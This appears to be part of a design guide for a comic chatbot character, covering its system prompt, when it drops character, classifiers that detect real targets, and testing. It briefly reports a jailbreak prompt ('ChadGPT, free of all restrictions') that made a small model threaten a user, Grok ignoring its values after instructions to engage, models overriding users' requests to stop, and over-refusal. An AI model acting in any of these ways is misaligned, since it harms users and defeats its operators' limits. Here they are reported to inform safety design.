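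Some evidence suggests that pressure to be engaging does damage. According to xAI's account of the "MechaHitler" episode, reproduced in Willison's *14 posts tagged “grok”*, the instructions sometimes made Grok "ignore its core values" in order to engage the user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye and identified six manipulative tactics, one of which was pressing the user with questions. Neither source isolates the effect of follow-up questions on a comic character, so leaving out such questions is a precaution. The character can still ask questions about its invented world.

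### A sample prompt

A better prompt specifies what the character wants, what it finds funny, where its schemes take place, whom it leaves alone and when it must stop. The example below turns the anarchist badger into a chatbot and gives the reason for each line.

- *"You are Grimble, a foul-mouthed badger who has tried 41 times to overthrow the Duke of Port Custard."* A character who only wants chaos will take any target a user offers. Grimble already has an enemy, so he has a reason to steer the conversation back to the Duke. The enemy is a duke because an invented priest or temple could too easily stand in for a real religion.
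- *"You think you are a genius, but your plans fail because you are vain, lazy and easily distracted by pudding."* This puts the laugh in Grimble's failure. Models tend to replace cunning with crude aggression when they play rogues, so the developer should add several sample jokes. Bad Rudi's prompt suggests that a model will copy its examples closely.
- *"Your schemes happen only in Port Custard, where you may break any law you like."* The permission matters because models sometimes decline to help anyone evade a rule, even an absurd one. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this "blind refusal". The town also needs a bank, a harbour and a pirate academy, so that Grimble has somewhere to take whatever the user suggests.
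- *"You mock powerful people for what they do and tease anyone else gently. You never mock race, religion, sex, disability, bodies or the dead. That's what dukes do."* Grimble hates the Duke for sneering at people, so if he sneered at them himself he would be no better. A reason like this may also cover cases missing from the list, such as where somebody grew up. Whether it works better than a bare rule is a craft judgement.
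- *"You never suggest harming real people or places, even as a joke, and never give methods that would work."* This line contains no comedy, in case the model treats a funny rule as part of the act. It is slightly stricter than the grid of targets and acts, which allows cartoon harm to the powerful, because that exception is hard to state briefly.
- *"Insult the user only if they ask for it, and stop if they seem hurt."* Bad Rudi's prompt told him to insult everyone from the start.
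- *"Ask questions about Port Custard, never for a real name, address or time."* This replaces the instruction to keep the user engaged.
- *"If the user may mean real harm, or asks you to stop, drop the voice. Say that you have stopped, speak plainly, and don't return to the voice in this conversation."* A model can't reliably tell when a danger has passed, so the simplest rule is not to go back. A user who only wanted a pause can start a new chat.

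Written limits change what models do. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested a "Safety Monitor" character, whose job is to refuse dangerous requests. On one set of attack prompts, it raised the refusal rate from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. In one example, a user told a small model to become "ChadGPT, free of all restrictions". The model played along and threatened the user, but refused when given the safety character. However, the safety character had no comic voice to maintain, and it still let through almost three in ten of the attacks in that set.

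The character's behavior also depends on the underlying model. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the "MechaHitler" posts on a system prompt, because other companies' models "can't be pushed into racism" by such a small change. Grimble's prompt would be a weak safeguard on a model with few restraints of its own.

### Five ways to answer

Suppose a user suggests robbing the bank on his high street. Grimble can reply in five ways.

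If a user proposes robbing a real bank on the high street, the character can move the scheme into the invented world: "The high street? Amateur. The Bank of Port Custard keeps its gold in a trifle." This preserves the eager agreement that makes such characters funny and lets the user keep playing. It fails if the user returns to the real bank, or if the invented bank has the same layout and alarm as the real one.

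Grimble can turn the joke on himself: "I tried to open an account once. They wanted identification and I only had a worm." Nobody else gets hurt, and the joke suits a vain character. This approach can go wrong when the real target becomes the reason for his humiliation. If Grimble is too frightened to enter a mosque, for instance, the joke makes Muslims look frightening. Self-mockery also gets tiresome if he does it every time.

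A reply that mocks the target's conduct is the only kind that keeps the real target in the joke, and it is the best kind for satire. Of a bank, the character might say, "They charge you for having no money, and I'm the criminal?" But the joke depends on the facts being true, and a model can invent a scandal as fluently as it recalls a real one. This kind of reply works for a person or an institution, which can be responsible for a decision, but not for a religious or ethnic group, because most prejudice begins with claims about "what they do".

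A refusal in Grimble's voice is clearer: "No. That bank has a real cashier in it, and all she ever did was lend me a pen." The user learns where the limit is without a lecture. Some users will treat the refusal as a challenge, though, and others may think he doesn't mean it.

Finally, the model can drop the character and answer plainly. Users are unlikely to mistake that for a joke. But if the model does it too often, the product is broken, and a user who was only playing may feel accused.

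The best evidence on how people take such replies concerns ordinary chatbots. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans rate replies to requests that could be innocent or malicious. One request was for classic jokes, which the participant wanted either for a light-hearted book or to offend a group of people. Participants rated flat refusals worst. Refusals that gave a reason or offered an alternative did better. The best was "partial compliance", a general answer that left out usable detail and never said no. It more than halved bad reactions compared with a flat refusal.

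Moving a scheme to Port Custard resembles partial compliance, because the user gets a cooperative answer without the part that could do harm. But none of the replies in the study was comic, and each conversation ended after one exchange. Participants also liked full compliance best, even when the researchers had given them a malicious motive, and the researchers didn't ask the people the jokes would target. The study can therefore help in choosing between replies only after their safety has been judged some other way.

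Zheng and colleagues also tested reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and found that they often ranked partial compliance lowest. A model may therefore not have learned to deflect, so a developer who wants good deflections should write examples of them.

### When to drop the character

The character should stop if the user says he intends to hurt someone or himself, describes a real preparation such as getting a weapon, or asks for a working method after a real target has come up. It should also stop if he says he isn't joking or asks for the game to end. Any one of these signals is enough. Without them, the character should stop if talk of harm comes with any two of a grievance, a time and a nearby location.

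These signals count even when the user puts them in fictional terms, as Jaswant Singh Chail did with *Star Wars*. Provocation is a poor signal, though. After the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI revised Grok's instructions to say it should avoid engaging directly with users who seemed to be provoking it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. That may suit an assistant on a public network, but most of the fun of talking to Grimble is provoking it.

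Models differ in how well they obey an instruction to stop. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested models playing a menacing game character, with instructions to stay in character and to respect a player's safety signals, which are requests to stop or soften the scene. Each model had 240 eight-round conversations with another model playing the users. Two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, overrode the safety signals in 58 and 62 per cent of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the opposite fault and broke character in 73 per cent.

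Haiku's breaks were most common when players tried to pause the scene or step outside the story, so a designer might want some of them. Ghate and colleagues suggest that each model falls back on what its training emphasised, which for Haiku was safety. If so, the last line of Grimble's prompt would need different wording for different models. A model that tends to keep playing needs the list of signals spelled out, while a model that stops too readily needs examples of harmless mischief.

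### Four conversations

The people in these conversations are invented, but the model should treat them as real.

**A nearby school.** A user writes, "Let's wreck the school at the end of my road." Grimble answers, "Not that one. The Port Custard Pirate Academy confiscated my hat, and we're going in disguised as a school dinner." He rules out the real school first, and his new scheme involves no wrecking. MediaPost reported that Bad Rudi joked about school bombings at its launch. Moving one of those jokes to a pirate academy would still keep the user thinking about bombing a school.

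Then the user writes, "They've made my life hell and I'm going back in on Monday." He has now given a place, a grievance and a time, so the model drops the character: "I'm stopping the joke, because this sounds serious. If you might hurt someone, or yourself, please call the emergency services now. If you're safe but dreading Monday, tell someone you trust today, and I can help you work out what to say." He may just be a bullied pupil who has to go back to class. The reply also suits that case, so a false alarm does much less harm.

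**A religious group.** A user makes Silberling's suggestion, "We should go to a synagogue." Grimble says, "Then I'll need trousers. I own one pair, and a hen lives in them." The joke is on Grimble and leaves the congregation out. Moving the outing to an invented temple would be a bad choice, because after the user's message any temple would stand for the synagogue. When the user asks what is wrong with Jews, Grimble says, "Nothing. Do you want to hear about the hen or not?" He rejects the premise and gives the user an easy way back to the game.

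A user writes about a politician, "Margaret Pell has cancelled the night trains. Destroy her." Grimble replies, "If she has, she owes me a bed. I've been on that bloody platform so long that a pigeon pays me rent." He says "if" because the model has only the user's word that she cancelled them. When the user asks him to mock her face, he says, "Her face never cancelled a train." The user then says that somebody should push her under one. Grimble answers, "No. I want her on the 7.42, standing up, next to a man eating an egg." He refuses the violence and brings the joke back to her job. If the user then mentioned which station she was visiting on Thursday, the model would have to drop the character.

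A user writes about a named colleague, "Martin in accounts put his name on my report again. I could kill him." Angry people often say this, so the words alone don't justify an emergency reply, but Grimble shouldn't joke about killing Martin either. He says, "That's low, and I steal from bins." The user then asks for an insult to post in the office chat. Grimble refuses because Martin is a private person and his colleagues would read it. He says, "No. I'll help you write a complaint your boss has to answer. I'll even leave out the swearing."

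The user replies, "Forget it. He walks to his car alone at six, and I want him scared." The model answers in its own voice: "I've stopped playing Grimble. I won't help you frighten Martin, and please don't go to the car park. If you think you might hurt him, call the emergency services or ask someone to stay with you. I can still help you write down what happened with the report." The offer of help gives an angry person something else to do that evening. The view that this works better than a refusal alone is a craft judgement.

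### The refusal that sounds like a wink

A refusal in a comic voice may sound insincere. Grimble habitually lies and boasts, so when he says he would never harm a bank, some users will think he means the opposite. Comedians create this effect on purpose when they deny something in a tone that invites disbelief. The studies of Archie Bunker and Colbert would suggest that a user who already wants to do harm has the most reason to take the refusal as insincere.

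Careful writing removes some of the ambiguity. A refusal should begin with "no" or something equally clear, and it shouldn't repeat the harmful idea to mock it. It also shouldn't blame lawyers or the company, because that implies Grimble would gladly agree if they weren't listening. The joke should be about something else, such as the pen or the hen, and the answer has to stay the same if the user asks again. Zheng and colleagues found that giving a reason makes a refusal more acceptable, but they didn't test whether people believed the reason. None of the studies described here compared a comic refusal with a plain one.

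The objection is therefore right about any case where safety depends on the user believing the answer. A comic refusal is enough for a tasteless request, since the joke doesn't get written even if the user suspects Grimble would have enjoyed writing it. If somebody may get hurt, the model should drop the character.

When a character with a voice and an animated avatar has to give a plain warning, the software should switch to an ordinary voice, stop the music and keep the avatar still. Bad Rudi's prompt asks for a voice that is "EXAGGERATED and WILD", and according to cyoungberg's file, separate instructions let his avatar start and stop music. A warning would be hard to take seriously in that voice with a panda dancing on the screen.

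## Detecting real targets with classifiers

A prompt like Grimble's makes a bad line less likely but can't rule one out, so the developer also needs a separate program to check each turn of the conversation. This is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. It can check the user's message, the character's reply before the user hears it, or both. Many companies already use a classifier to catch abusive language, but that kind of filter suits a comment section much better than a comedy character who is supposed to swear.

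### Why a toxicity filter picks the wrong lines

Toxicity filters score text for rudeness from 0 to 1, as Google's Perspective did in the study of Chinese models. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) gives sample scores from another filter, Detoxify: 0.84 for "[Name] is a lyin POS!", 0.51 for "Catch them and throw them all in prison" and 0.10 for "Time to boycott Amazon". A developer who blocked everything above 0.7 would block much of Grimble's ordinary conversation but allow the call for mass arrests.

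Swear words account for much of what some classifiers rate as toxic. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) put words into template sentences and scored them with Perspective. Offensive words averaged 0.48 and the rest 0.11. In *Critical Perspectives* (2023), 52 per cent of the test examples that Perspective rated toxic contained a swear word, compared with 11.6 per cent of those that GPT-3 rated toxic. Some newer products treat swearing itself as a violation. NVIDIA's Aegis has a category for text with "swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language", according to *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026).

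Perspective is unsuitable for new products because Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026 (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). But researchers tested it so thoroughly that its record still shows where such filters go wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, pairing hateful sentences with harmless ones that look similar. Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is designed to detect attacks on people because of who they are, correctly passed 98 per cent of the harmless swearing. Replacing a toxicity score with a hate score therefore prevents most of the false alarms caused by swearing.

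But a hate score covers only part of the character's rule. HateCheck labels "I will hurt you" as non-hateful because it doesn't attack anyone as a member of a protected group, so even a perfect hate filter would let Grimble make that threat against Martin in accounts.

Polite hostility is harder for classifiers to catch. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries during 2024. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements that mostly avoid slurs, Perspective missed 75.4 per cent of the hateful texts and OpenAI's service missed 33.2 per cent. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, but both services also missed more than half of the hateful texts in a collection of real posts. A classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) caught 196 of 316 toxic comments, and the ones it missed tended to be indirect or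 to depend on context.

Blocking single words, as somebody apparently did with "vulgar" on Grok, is cruder still.

### Finding the target

A check that fits the character's rule has to start with the target. It can run in five steps:

1. Find every person, group, institution and place that the line refers to, named or not.
2. Decide whether each one is real, invented or ambiguous.
3. Classify what the line does to it.
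4. Look up the combination in the written rule.
5. Allow the line, rewrite it, refuse, or escalate.

Researchers have treated the target of a post as a separate question from whether the post is offensive since at least 2019. *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced OLID, a dataset of 14,100 tweets with three levels of labels. The first records whether a tweet is offensive, the second whether the offence has a target, and the third whether that target is an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event.

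The models they trained scored lower at each level. The scores are F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its flags that are right, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged across the categories, the best model scored 0.80 on offensiveness, 0.69 on whether there was a target and 0.47 on which kind. Both neural networks scored zero on the "something else" category, which had only 395 training examples and mixed very different things. A comic character's banks, airports and football disasters would all fall into this category. The dataset became a standard test, and *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that used it, to which 115 teams submitted results.

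Modern models still have trouble identifying institutions as targets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label online posts from arguments about AI. Among 88 posts that both the model and human readers considered toxic, the model and the readers disagreed about the target in 30, and 17 of those disagreements involved platforms, institutions or the "other" category. Only five reversed the two sides of the argument. Some of the disagreement may come from overlapping labels, since a company that sells AI is also an institution that promotes it.

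Software that looks only for proper names will find "Leeds" and miss "the school at the end of my road". A developer can instead give a language model the recent conversation along with the latest line, and ask it to list every description and pronoun that refers to a person or thing. When Bad Rudi proposed to "crash it, light it up", "it" meant the synagogue that Silberling had just suggested. Perspective got over 99 per cent of HateCheck's pronoun tests right, but each of those tests puts the group and the pronoun in the same short text by a single speaker.

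A classifier needs a list of aliases to recognize nicknames. Even with the list, a nickname may match several people, because "Fergie" can be a football manager, a duchess or an American singer. Context usually shows who is meant, and for the character's purposes it often doesn't matter, since all three are real.

### Deciding whether the target is real

The easiest list to compile is of the names the writer invented for the character, such as Port Custard, its Duke and the Moon Weasels. The software can treat these as fictional unless the conversation shows that they stand for real targets. For all other names, it needs a knowledge base, a database of known people, organisations and places with facts about each.

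A classifier's memory is not a reliable way to tell whether a target is real. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight safety classifiers. On a test of publicly available facts about people, without internet access, the larger model answered 29.7 per cent of questions correctly and 51.1 per cent wrongly. The smaller one answered 14.2 per cent correctly and 55.8 per cent wrongly. Recalling a fact about somebody is harder than knowing that they exist, but a model with these results could easily mistake a minor politician for a fictional one.

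A missing entry doesn't show that somebody is invented, because hardly any private person has one. Nor does an entry prove that a target is real, since Paddington is both a London railway station and a fictional bear. The classifier has to decide these cases from the conversation, and one of the most useful clues is the word "my". A user who mentions "my road" or "my boss" is nearly always talking about something real. A first name alone in a limerick can be treated as invented, but adding a surname, an employer or a street should change that.

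The software should treat "the school near me" as a specific place, even though the phrase gives no name to look up and the developer may not know where the user is. The phrase refers to a real school that the user can walk to. The software should not try to identify the school, because the name wouldn't change the decision and the company would end up storing it alongside a joke about wrecking the building.

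Real names also turn up inside fiction. If a user asks for a story in which Grimble kidnaps the real prime minister, the invented story has a real target. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image filters, includes a policy for games and creative platforms that blocks real gore unless a fictional setting appears in the same picture, such as a game screenshot laid over real footage. That may suit a game shop, but a comic character always speaks in a fictional setting, so the same exception would excuse everything it says, even about real people. The software should record the setting and the target separately.

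Coded references are the hardest to detect because the words are harmless and the meaning depends on who is listening. Some football crowds, for example, use "Munich" as a taunt about a plane crash. A written policy can at least make the classifier check for them. The sample policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) covers harm conveyed through "coded language, dog whistles, false claims, or seemingly neutral statements". Ghate and colleagues go further in the rule for their menacing game character, whose targets must stay inside the game's world. Naming a real group as a target is a clear breach, and so is inventing an ideology that mirrors real hatred of a religion or an ethnic group. Rhetoric that drifts towards real categories without naming one is a partial breach.

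A graded label like this is useful for the Moon Weasels. If they are given one detail that matches a real people, the software can allow the joke and keep checking for a second detail. However, any list of codes will go out of date.

### Classifying the act

Explicit violence is the easiest act to recognise. Perspective flagged all of HateCheck's threats against protected groups, and training data is now more varied. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) introduced 30,000 comments from Reddit, Parler and a forum for incels (men who blame women for their lack of sex), labelled for violence and threats. Models trained on these comments worked well on an older YouTube dataset, and vice versa, so a detector can work on a platform that wasn't in its training data. These datasets don't include comedy like the cartoon panda's, though, and a detector trained on sincere threats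 will probably flag the gravy bomb in Port Custard. That does no harm if the target has already been labelled as invented.

Approval and encouragement are less obvious. The language models in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) flagged some texts only because they mentioned mildly sensitive words, and passed some harmful texts that lacked the usual wording of a threat. A comedy character's "Let's" also lacks that wording, so the classifier's instructions should ask whether the line proposes, invites or welcomes harm, and should include examples in a cheerful voice.

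No classifier can recognise a false accusation from its wording. The lie about Liverpool supporters and the true account of the police's failures at Hillsborough could have the same grammar and tone. The software can check a serious accusation against a trusted source and treat it as false if it finds no support. This will sometimes block a true claim that isn't in the source, but that is a small loss for a comic badger.

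#### Quotation and endorsement

A character may repeat a hateful opinion to mock the people who hold it. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and a person who says "he called them vermin" mentions the insult without using it. Filters handle this distinction badly. Perspective's identity score correctly classified only 15.6 per cent of HateCheck's sentences that quoted hate to condemn it.

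*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it, with hateful statements and replies that people had written to rebut them. GPT-4 mistook 20 per cent of the mentions for uses. When asked the more practical question of whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.89 per cent of the rebuttals. The error rate was about 12 per cent for rebuttals that defended Jews and 1 per cent for those that defended women.

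A better prompt removed most of these mistakes. When the researchers explained the distinction, gave examples and told the model to work through the question in steps, it wrongly flagged only 1.55 per cent of rebuttals. The share of real hate speech it caught fell slightly, from 80 to 77.6 per cent.

Those figures describe GPT-4, a model from 2023, but the mistake hasn't gone away. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 sometimes treats a statement that a chatbot has attributed to someone else, or denied, as the chatbot's own opinion. A classifier can also be too lenient. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can hide behind quotation, and a filter that excused every mention would let through a slur introduced with "some badgers say". The classification should therefore depend on how the quoted opinion is used. If Grimble quotes the Duke on foreigners and then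 ridicules the Duke, the quotation has a purpose, but if he adds nothing, the opinion should be treated as his own.

#### Satire and humour

Satire detectors classify whether a text is satire, which doesn't establish whether it incites against a real target. They have typically been trained on articles from satirical websites and ordinary news reports, so a model can do well by recognising a publication's house style. HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors, leaves out humour because a test needs agreed answers, and the people interviewed for it disagreed about when a joke is hateful, which one of them called "a value judgment thing".

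Grimble is always joking, so a detector that correctly labelled the synagogue line as humour would give the developer no reason to block it. Meta's current test for satire is more useful because it depends on whether the joke ridicules its own offensive content. However, general-purpose models still misjudge some jokes by real people. Of the 654 harmless posts in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, GPT-5-mini flagged 32 as toxic. Seven of these were jokes, satire, quotations or remarks people made about themselves, and 13 criticised AI companies or products in strong language.

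### Applying the rule and choosing a response

The fourth step is to combine the target and the act under the grid. The SafePyramid tests suggest that pasting the whole grid into a language model's instructions and asking for a verdict works badly. The tests contain 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a written policy. In the first version the rules are independent, in the second some rules have exceptions or conditions, and the third puts the same structure in newly invented terms. The model has to name every rule the conversation breaks and no others.

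GPT-5.5 got the whole answer right in 54.0 per cent of cases with independent rules, 35.3 per cent with exceptions and 12.9 per cent with invented terms. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6, 2.0 and 0.2 per cent. A developer should expect better results in practice, because each test conversation broke around six rules on average and one mistake made the whole answer wrong, whereas Grimble's lines will seldom break more than one rule. But both models did much worse when rules had exceptions, which is a concern because the grid contains several.

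Asking about one rule at a time, with only the relevant parts of the policy attached, helped a great deal. On the version with exceptions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's score rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5's rose from 35.3 to 51.5. The natural design is therefore to have the classifier answer small questions, such as whether the target is a private person and whether the line proposes harm, and have a few lines of ordinary code look up the decision in the grid. The code applies the exceptions consistently and records which answer led to the decision.

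Even the best models did badly with policies written in invented terms they had to learn first, so the writer should phrase the rule for Grimble's classifier in plain words. Grimble's own prompt can still say "that's what dukes do".

Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception because a phrase seems to match it, and overlook other details that rule it out. The grid makes an exception for users who ask for a roast, so a model could wrongly excuse a joke about the user's sister because the user said "roast me" earlier in the conversation. A separate question, "Is the target the person who asked?", would prevent that.

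The table shows some outcomes for the badger. The last line is a user's message, and the rest are drafts of Grimble's replies.

| Line | Target | Act | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We'll flood the Bank of Port Custard with gravy." | Invented | Urges harm | Allow |
| "The Duke says foreigners smell. The man bathes in soup." | Invented duke, real group in a quotation | Mocks the duke | Allow |
| "That school of yours wants a wrecking ball." | Real, specific, unnamed | Wishes harm | Rewrite |
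| "Martin in accounts has been robbing the till for years." | Real private person | Unsupported accusation | Refuse |
| "I know which bus she gets home, and I'm bringing a knife." | Real person | States a plan | Escalate |

To rewrite a line, the software sends the draft back to the model with a short instruction, such as "move this scheme to Port Custard", and checks the new version the same way. If that version also fails, the software should give a refusal that the writer prepared beforehand, because repeated attempts slow the conversation and create more chances for a bad line to pass the check. Some rewrites need a different kind of instruction. For example, a synagogue shouldn't become an invented temple, for the reason given when Grimble answered Silberling's suggestion.

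On escalation, the model drops the character at once, and the software may also pass the conversation to a person. Hartmann and colleagues describe systems that send only borderline content to human moderators. They also note that Jigsaw advised against leaving moderation entirely to its software. A private chat is more sensitive than a public comment, so the developer should tell users beforehand that staff may read flagged conversations.

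### Fixed categories or a written policy

Developers can choose between two kinds of classifier. One kind learns a fixed list of categories from thousands of labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard works this way, and so did Perspective. The other kind receives a written policy with each text and applies that policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier infers the policy from labelled examples instead of reading it directly, so developers must retrain it whenever the policy changes.

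A fixed classifier also reflects its makers' priorities. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement among three of them on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge reached 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.30 and 0.34 with the other two. Llama Guard's categories come from Meta's usage policy and emphasize privacy and intellectual property. None of the three has a category for jokes about a real place that would be fine about an imaginary one, so a developer who wants that distinction needs a written policy or a newly trained model.

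Written policies don't guarantee better judgement. On OpenAI's internal test, which required the right answer under several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3 per cent and the smaller one 43.6. The much bigger GPT-5 scored 43.2 with reasoning. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. No developer has that many labelled jokes at launch, but one who later collects them should consider training a classifier.

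A reasoning classifier can also miss implied harm. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) gave the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model polite instructions for a household robot. In one, a user says the cat always jumps on the stove and needs to learn a lesson, then asks the robot to turn the stove on. The classifier let such instructions through in 69 to 74 per cent of trials, depending on the policy. The policies copied the categories of two general-purpose filters, and a policy that mentioned pets might have done better. The badger's policy should likewise describe the harmful outcome as well as the language to flag.

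OpenAI has since published ready-made policies for the same classifier in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), including one on romantic or violent role-play. The policies are meant for products that teenagers use, and OpenAI calls them a starting point. A developer building a comic character for adults could reuse their layout but would need to set different limits.

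#### Delay and live voice

Reasoning adds delay, and the table compares the delay per check in three studies. Hardware and test texts differed between the studies, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Classifier | Rules | Delay per check |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | Fixed categories | 0.03 to 0.11 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | Fixed categories | 0.06 to 0.28 seconds |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Written policy, no reasoning | 0.03 seconds |
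| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Written policy, with reasoning | 13.3 seconds |

*BabelSafe* (2026) reports the longer Llama Guard delays and the 13.3 seconds, *RealGuard* (2026) reports the shorter Llama Guard delays, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports the Nemotron figure. The Nemotron result matters most to a developer because it shows that a classifier can apply a custom policy about as fast as one with fixed categories, though Nemotron is slower with reasoning switched on.

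Several recent designs try to keep the benefit of reasoning while spending less time on it. The classifier in *AdaGuard* (2026) learned to reason on only roughly half of cases. *RealGuard* replaces written reasoning with internal calculation. Its largest version took 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a similar classifier that writes out its reasoning, and it scored slightly better on requests, with an F1 of 82.8 against 81.0. Simple questions may also need little reasoning. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more time to think, it improved considerably on policies with exceptions or invented terms, but hardly at all on independent rules. Splitting the grid into small questions could therefore save time as well as prevent mistakes.

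A user may put up with a second's wait in a text chat, but 13 seconds of silence in a live voice conversation would sound like a dropped call. When speech software reads out text that the model has already written, a fast classifier can check the line before the panda says it. A 25-word reply takes about ten seconds to say, so with longer replies the software can check the second sentence while the user listens to the first.

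A slower classifier can run in the background. OpenAI runs its internal version this way in some products, so that users don't have to wait but the company can still step in. With voice, a background check may finish too late to stop a line from being spoken, but it can still stop the next one. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, described in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), offers a compromise. It gives its verdict in the first token it generates and an explanation only on request.

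The user's speech is harder to check. Gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text, so the software must transcribe what the user says, and the transcript loses the tone of voice that might show whether "I could kill him" expressed exasperation or a threat. A few newer classifiers, including GuardReasoner-Omni, accept audio directly.

Developers should check the classifier in every language the character speaks. One user, for example, asked Grok to roast the Swiss finance minister in German. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the original tests to ten languages, and Nemotron 3.5 was trained on twelve.

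### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2,000 of a character's 1,000,000 conversation turns, or 0.2 per cent, break the rule. A fast filter catches 90 per cent of those (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 998,000 harmless turns (its false-positive rate). A slower classifier then examines only the flagged turns, keeping 95 per cent of the true flags and 5 per cent of the false ones.

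| | Flags | True | False | Share of flags that are right | Share of rule-breaking turns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 11,780 | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% | 90% |
| Both stages | 2,209 | 1,710 | 499 | 77% | 85.5% |

The fast filter wrongly flags only a small share of harmless turns, but these outnumber offending turns by 499 to 1, so 85 per cent of its flags are wrong. The share of correct flags falls as the character breaks the rule less often. If only 0.02 per cent of turns broke it, that share would drop to about 2 per cent after the first stage and 25 per cent after the second.

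OpenAI uses the same arrangement for some subjects, with small, fast classifiers selecting what a reasoning model then reviews. This saves waiting time because fewer than 12 in every 1,000 turns reach the reasoning model. Users whose turns do reach it would still notice the 13.3-second wait, and most of them would have done nothing wrong.

The second stage also saves reviewers' time. If a person needed 30 seconds to read each flag, the fast filter alone would create about 98 hours of work, compared with about 18 for both stages together. Computing costs little by comparison. AI Viewer's *OpenAI*, a catalogue page, listed the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model in April 2026 at $0.075 per million input tokens. At 2,800 tokens a check, about the average for SafePyramid's middle level, checking all million turns would cost $210, and checking only the flagged ones would cost about $2.50. The reasoning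 the model writes would cost extra. A company that runs its own models pays for hardware instead, and OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of the total computing in some of its launches.

The example probably overstates how well the fast filter would perform. On ToxiGen, Perspective had a false-positive rate of 1.2 per cent, close to the one assumed here, but it caught only 24.6 per cent of the hateful texts. At those rates, the first stage would catch 492 of the 2,000 bad turns and raise 11,976 false alarms. The other 1,508 bad turns would never reach the second stage. The first stage should therefore flag more turns, even if that means more false alarms, and the second should filter those out. The second stage may also filter out fewer false alarms than expected, because different classifiers often wrongly flag the same harmless lines.

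### What each mistake costs

When the filter misses a line, the person or group in it may be hurt. A congregation may hear a proposal to burn its building, or a bereaved family may read a joke about a crash. The company also faces a public incident and can no longer claim ignorance. If the user was serious, he may have gone on without anyone interrupting him.

False alarms spoil jokes and, if there are too many, the whole product. They also affect some groups more than others. In Hartmann and colleagues' audit, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jews, although half were harmless. A comic character behind such a filter would often go quiet when a Jewish user mentioned his own life. The kind of response matters too. A user may not notice a needless rewrite, but a needless emergency message implies that a harmless user sounds dangerous.

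In the worked example, adding the second stage prevents false alarms on 9,481 harmless turns but lets through 90 more bad ones, or about 105 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. That is a good tradeoff when the miss is a tasteless joke about a minister's hair. But many developers would rather accept 105 false alarms than miss a proposal to attack a real school or synagogue. They can have the fast filter trigger an immediate rewrite whenever it flags possible violence against a real place, and use the second stage only for milder content.

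## Testing the character before release and watching it afterwards

The rate in the worked example, 0.2 per cent of turns breaking the rule, was an assumption. Before release, a developer has to measure the real rate and find out how much of it comes from the character, since the underlying model may break the rule just as often without the badger persona.

### A matched test

In a matched test, testers give the same requests to the plain model and to the character. They write each request twice, changing only the target, so one version suggests a trip to the invented Port Custard station and the other a trip to Leeds station. This gives four combinations of model and target.

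Most of the requests should be as harmless as Silberling's suggestion of a synagogue. Some should contain signals that ought to end the joke, such as a grievance and a time. Others should ask for jokes the rule allows about real targets, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. To test requests about private people, testers can make up someone like Martin in accounts, since the model should treat him as real anyway.

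Scorers then record whether each reply breaks the rule, whether it refuses something the rule allows, and whether it is funny. Each row of the invented results below covers 400 prompts.

| Model and target | Broke the rule | Refused needlessly | Funny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, invented target | 4 (1%) | 48 (12%) | 14% |
| Plain model, real target | 8 (2%) | 80 (20%) | 11% |
| Character, invented target | 6 (1.5%) | 8 (2%) | 61% |
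| Character, real target | 28 (7%) | 36 (9%) | 47% |

A reply about an invented target can still break the rule if it gives a method that would work or brings in a real target the user never mentioned.

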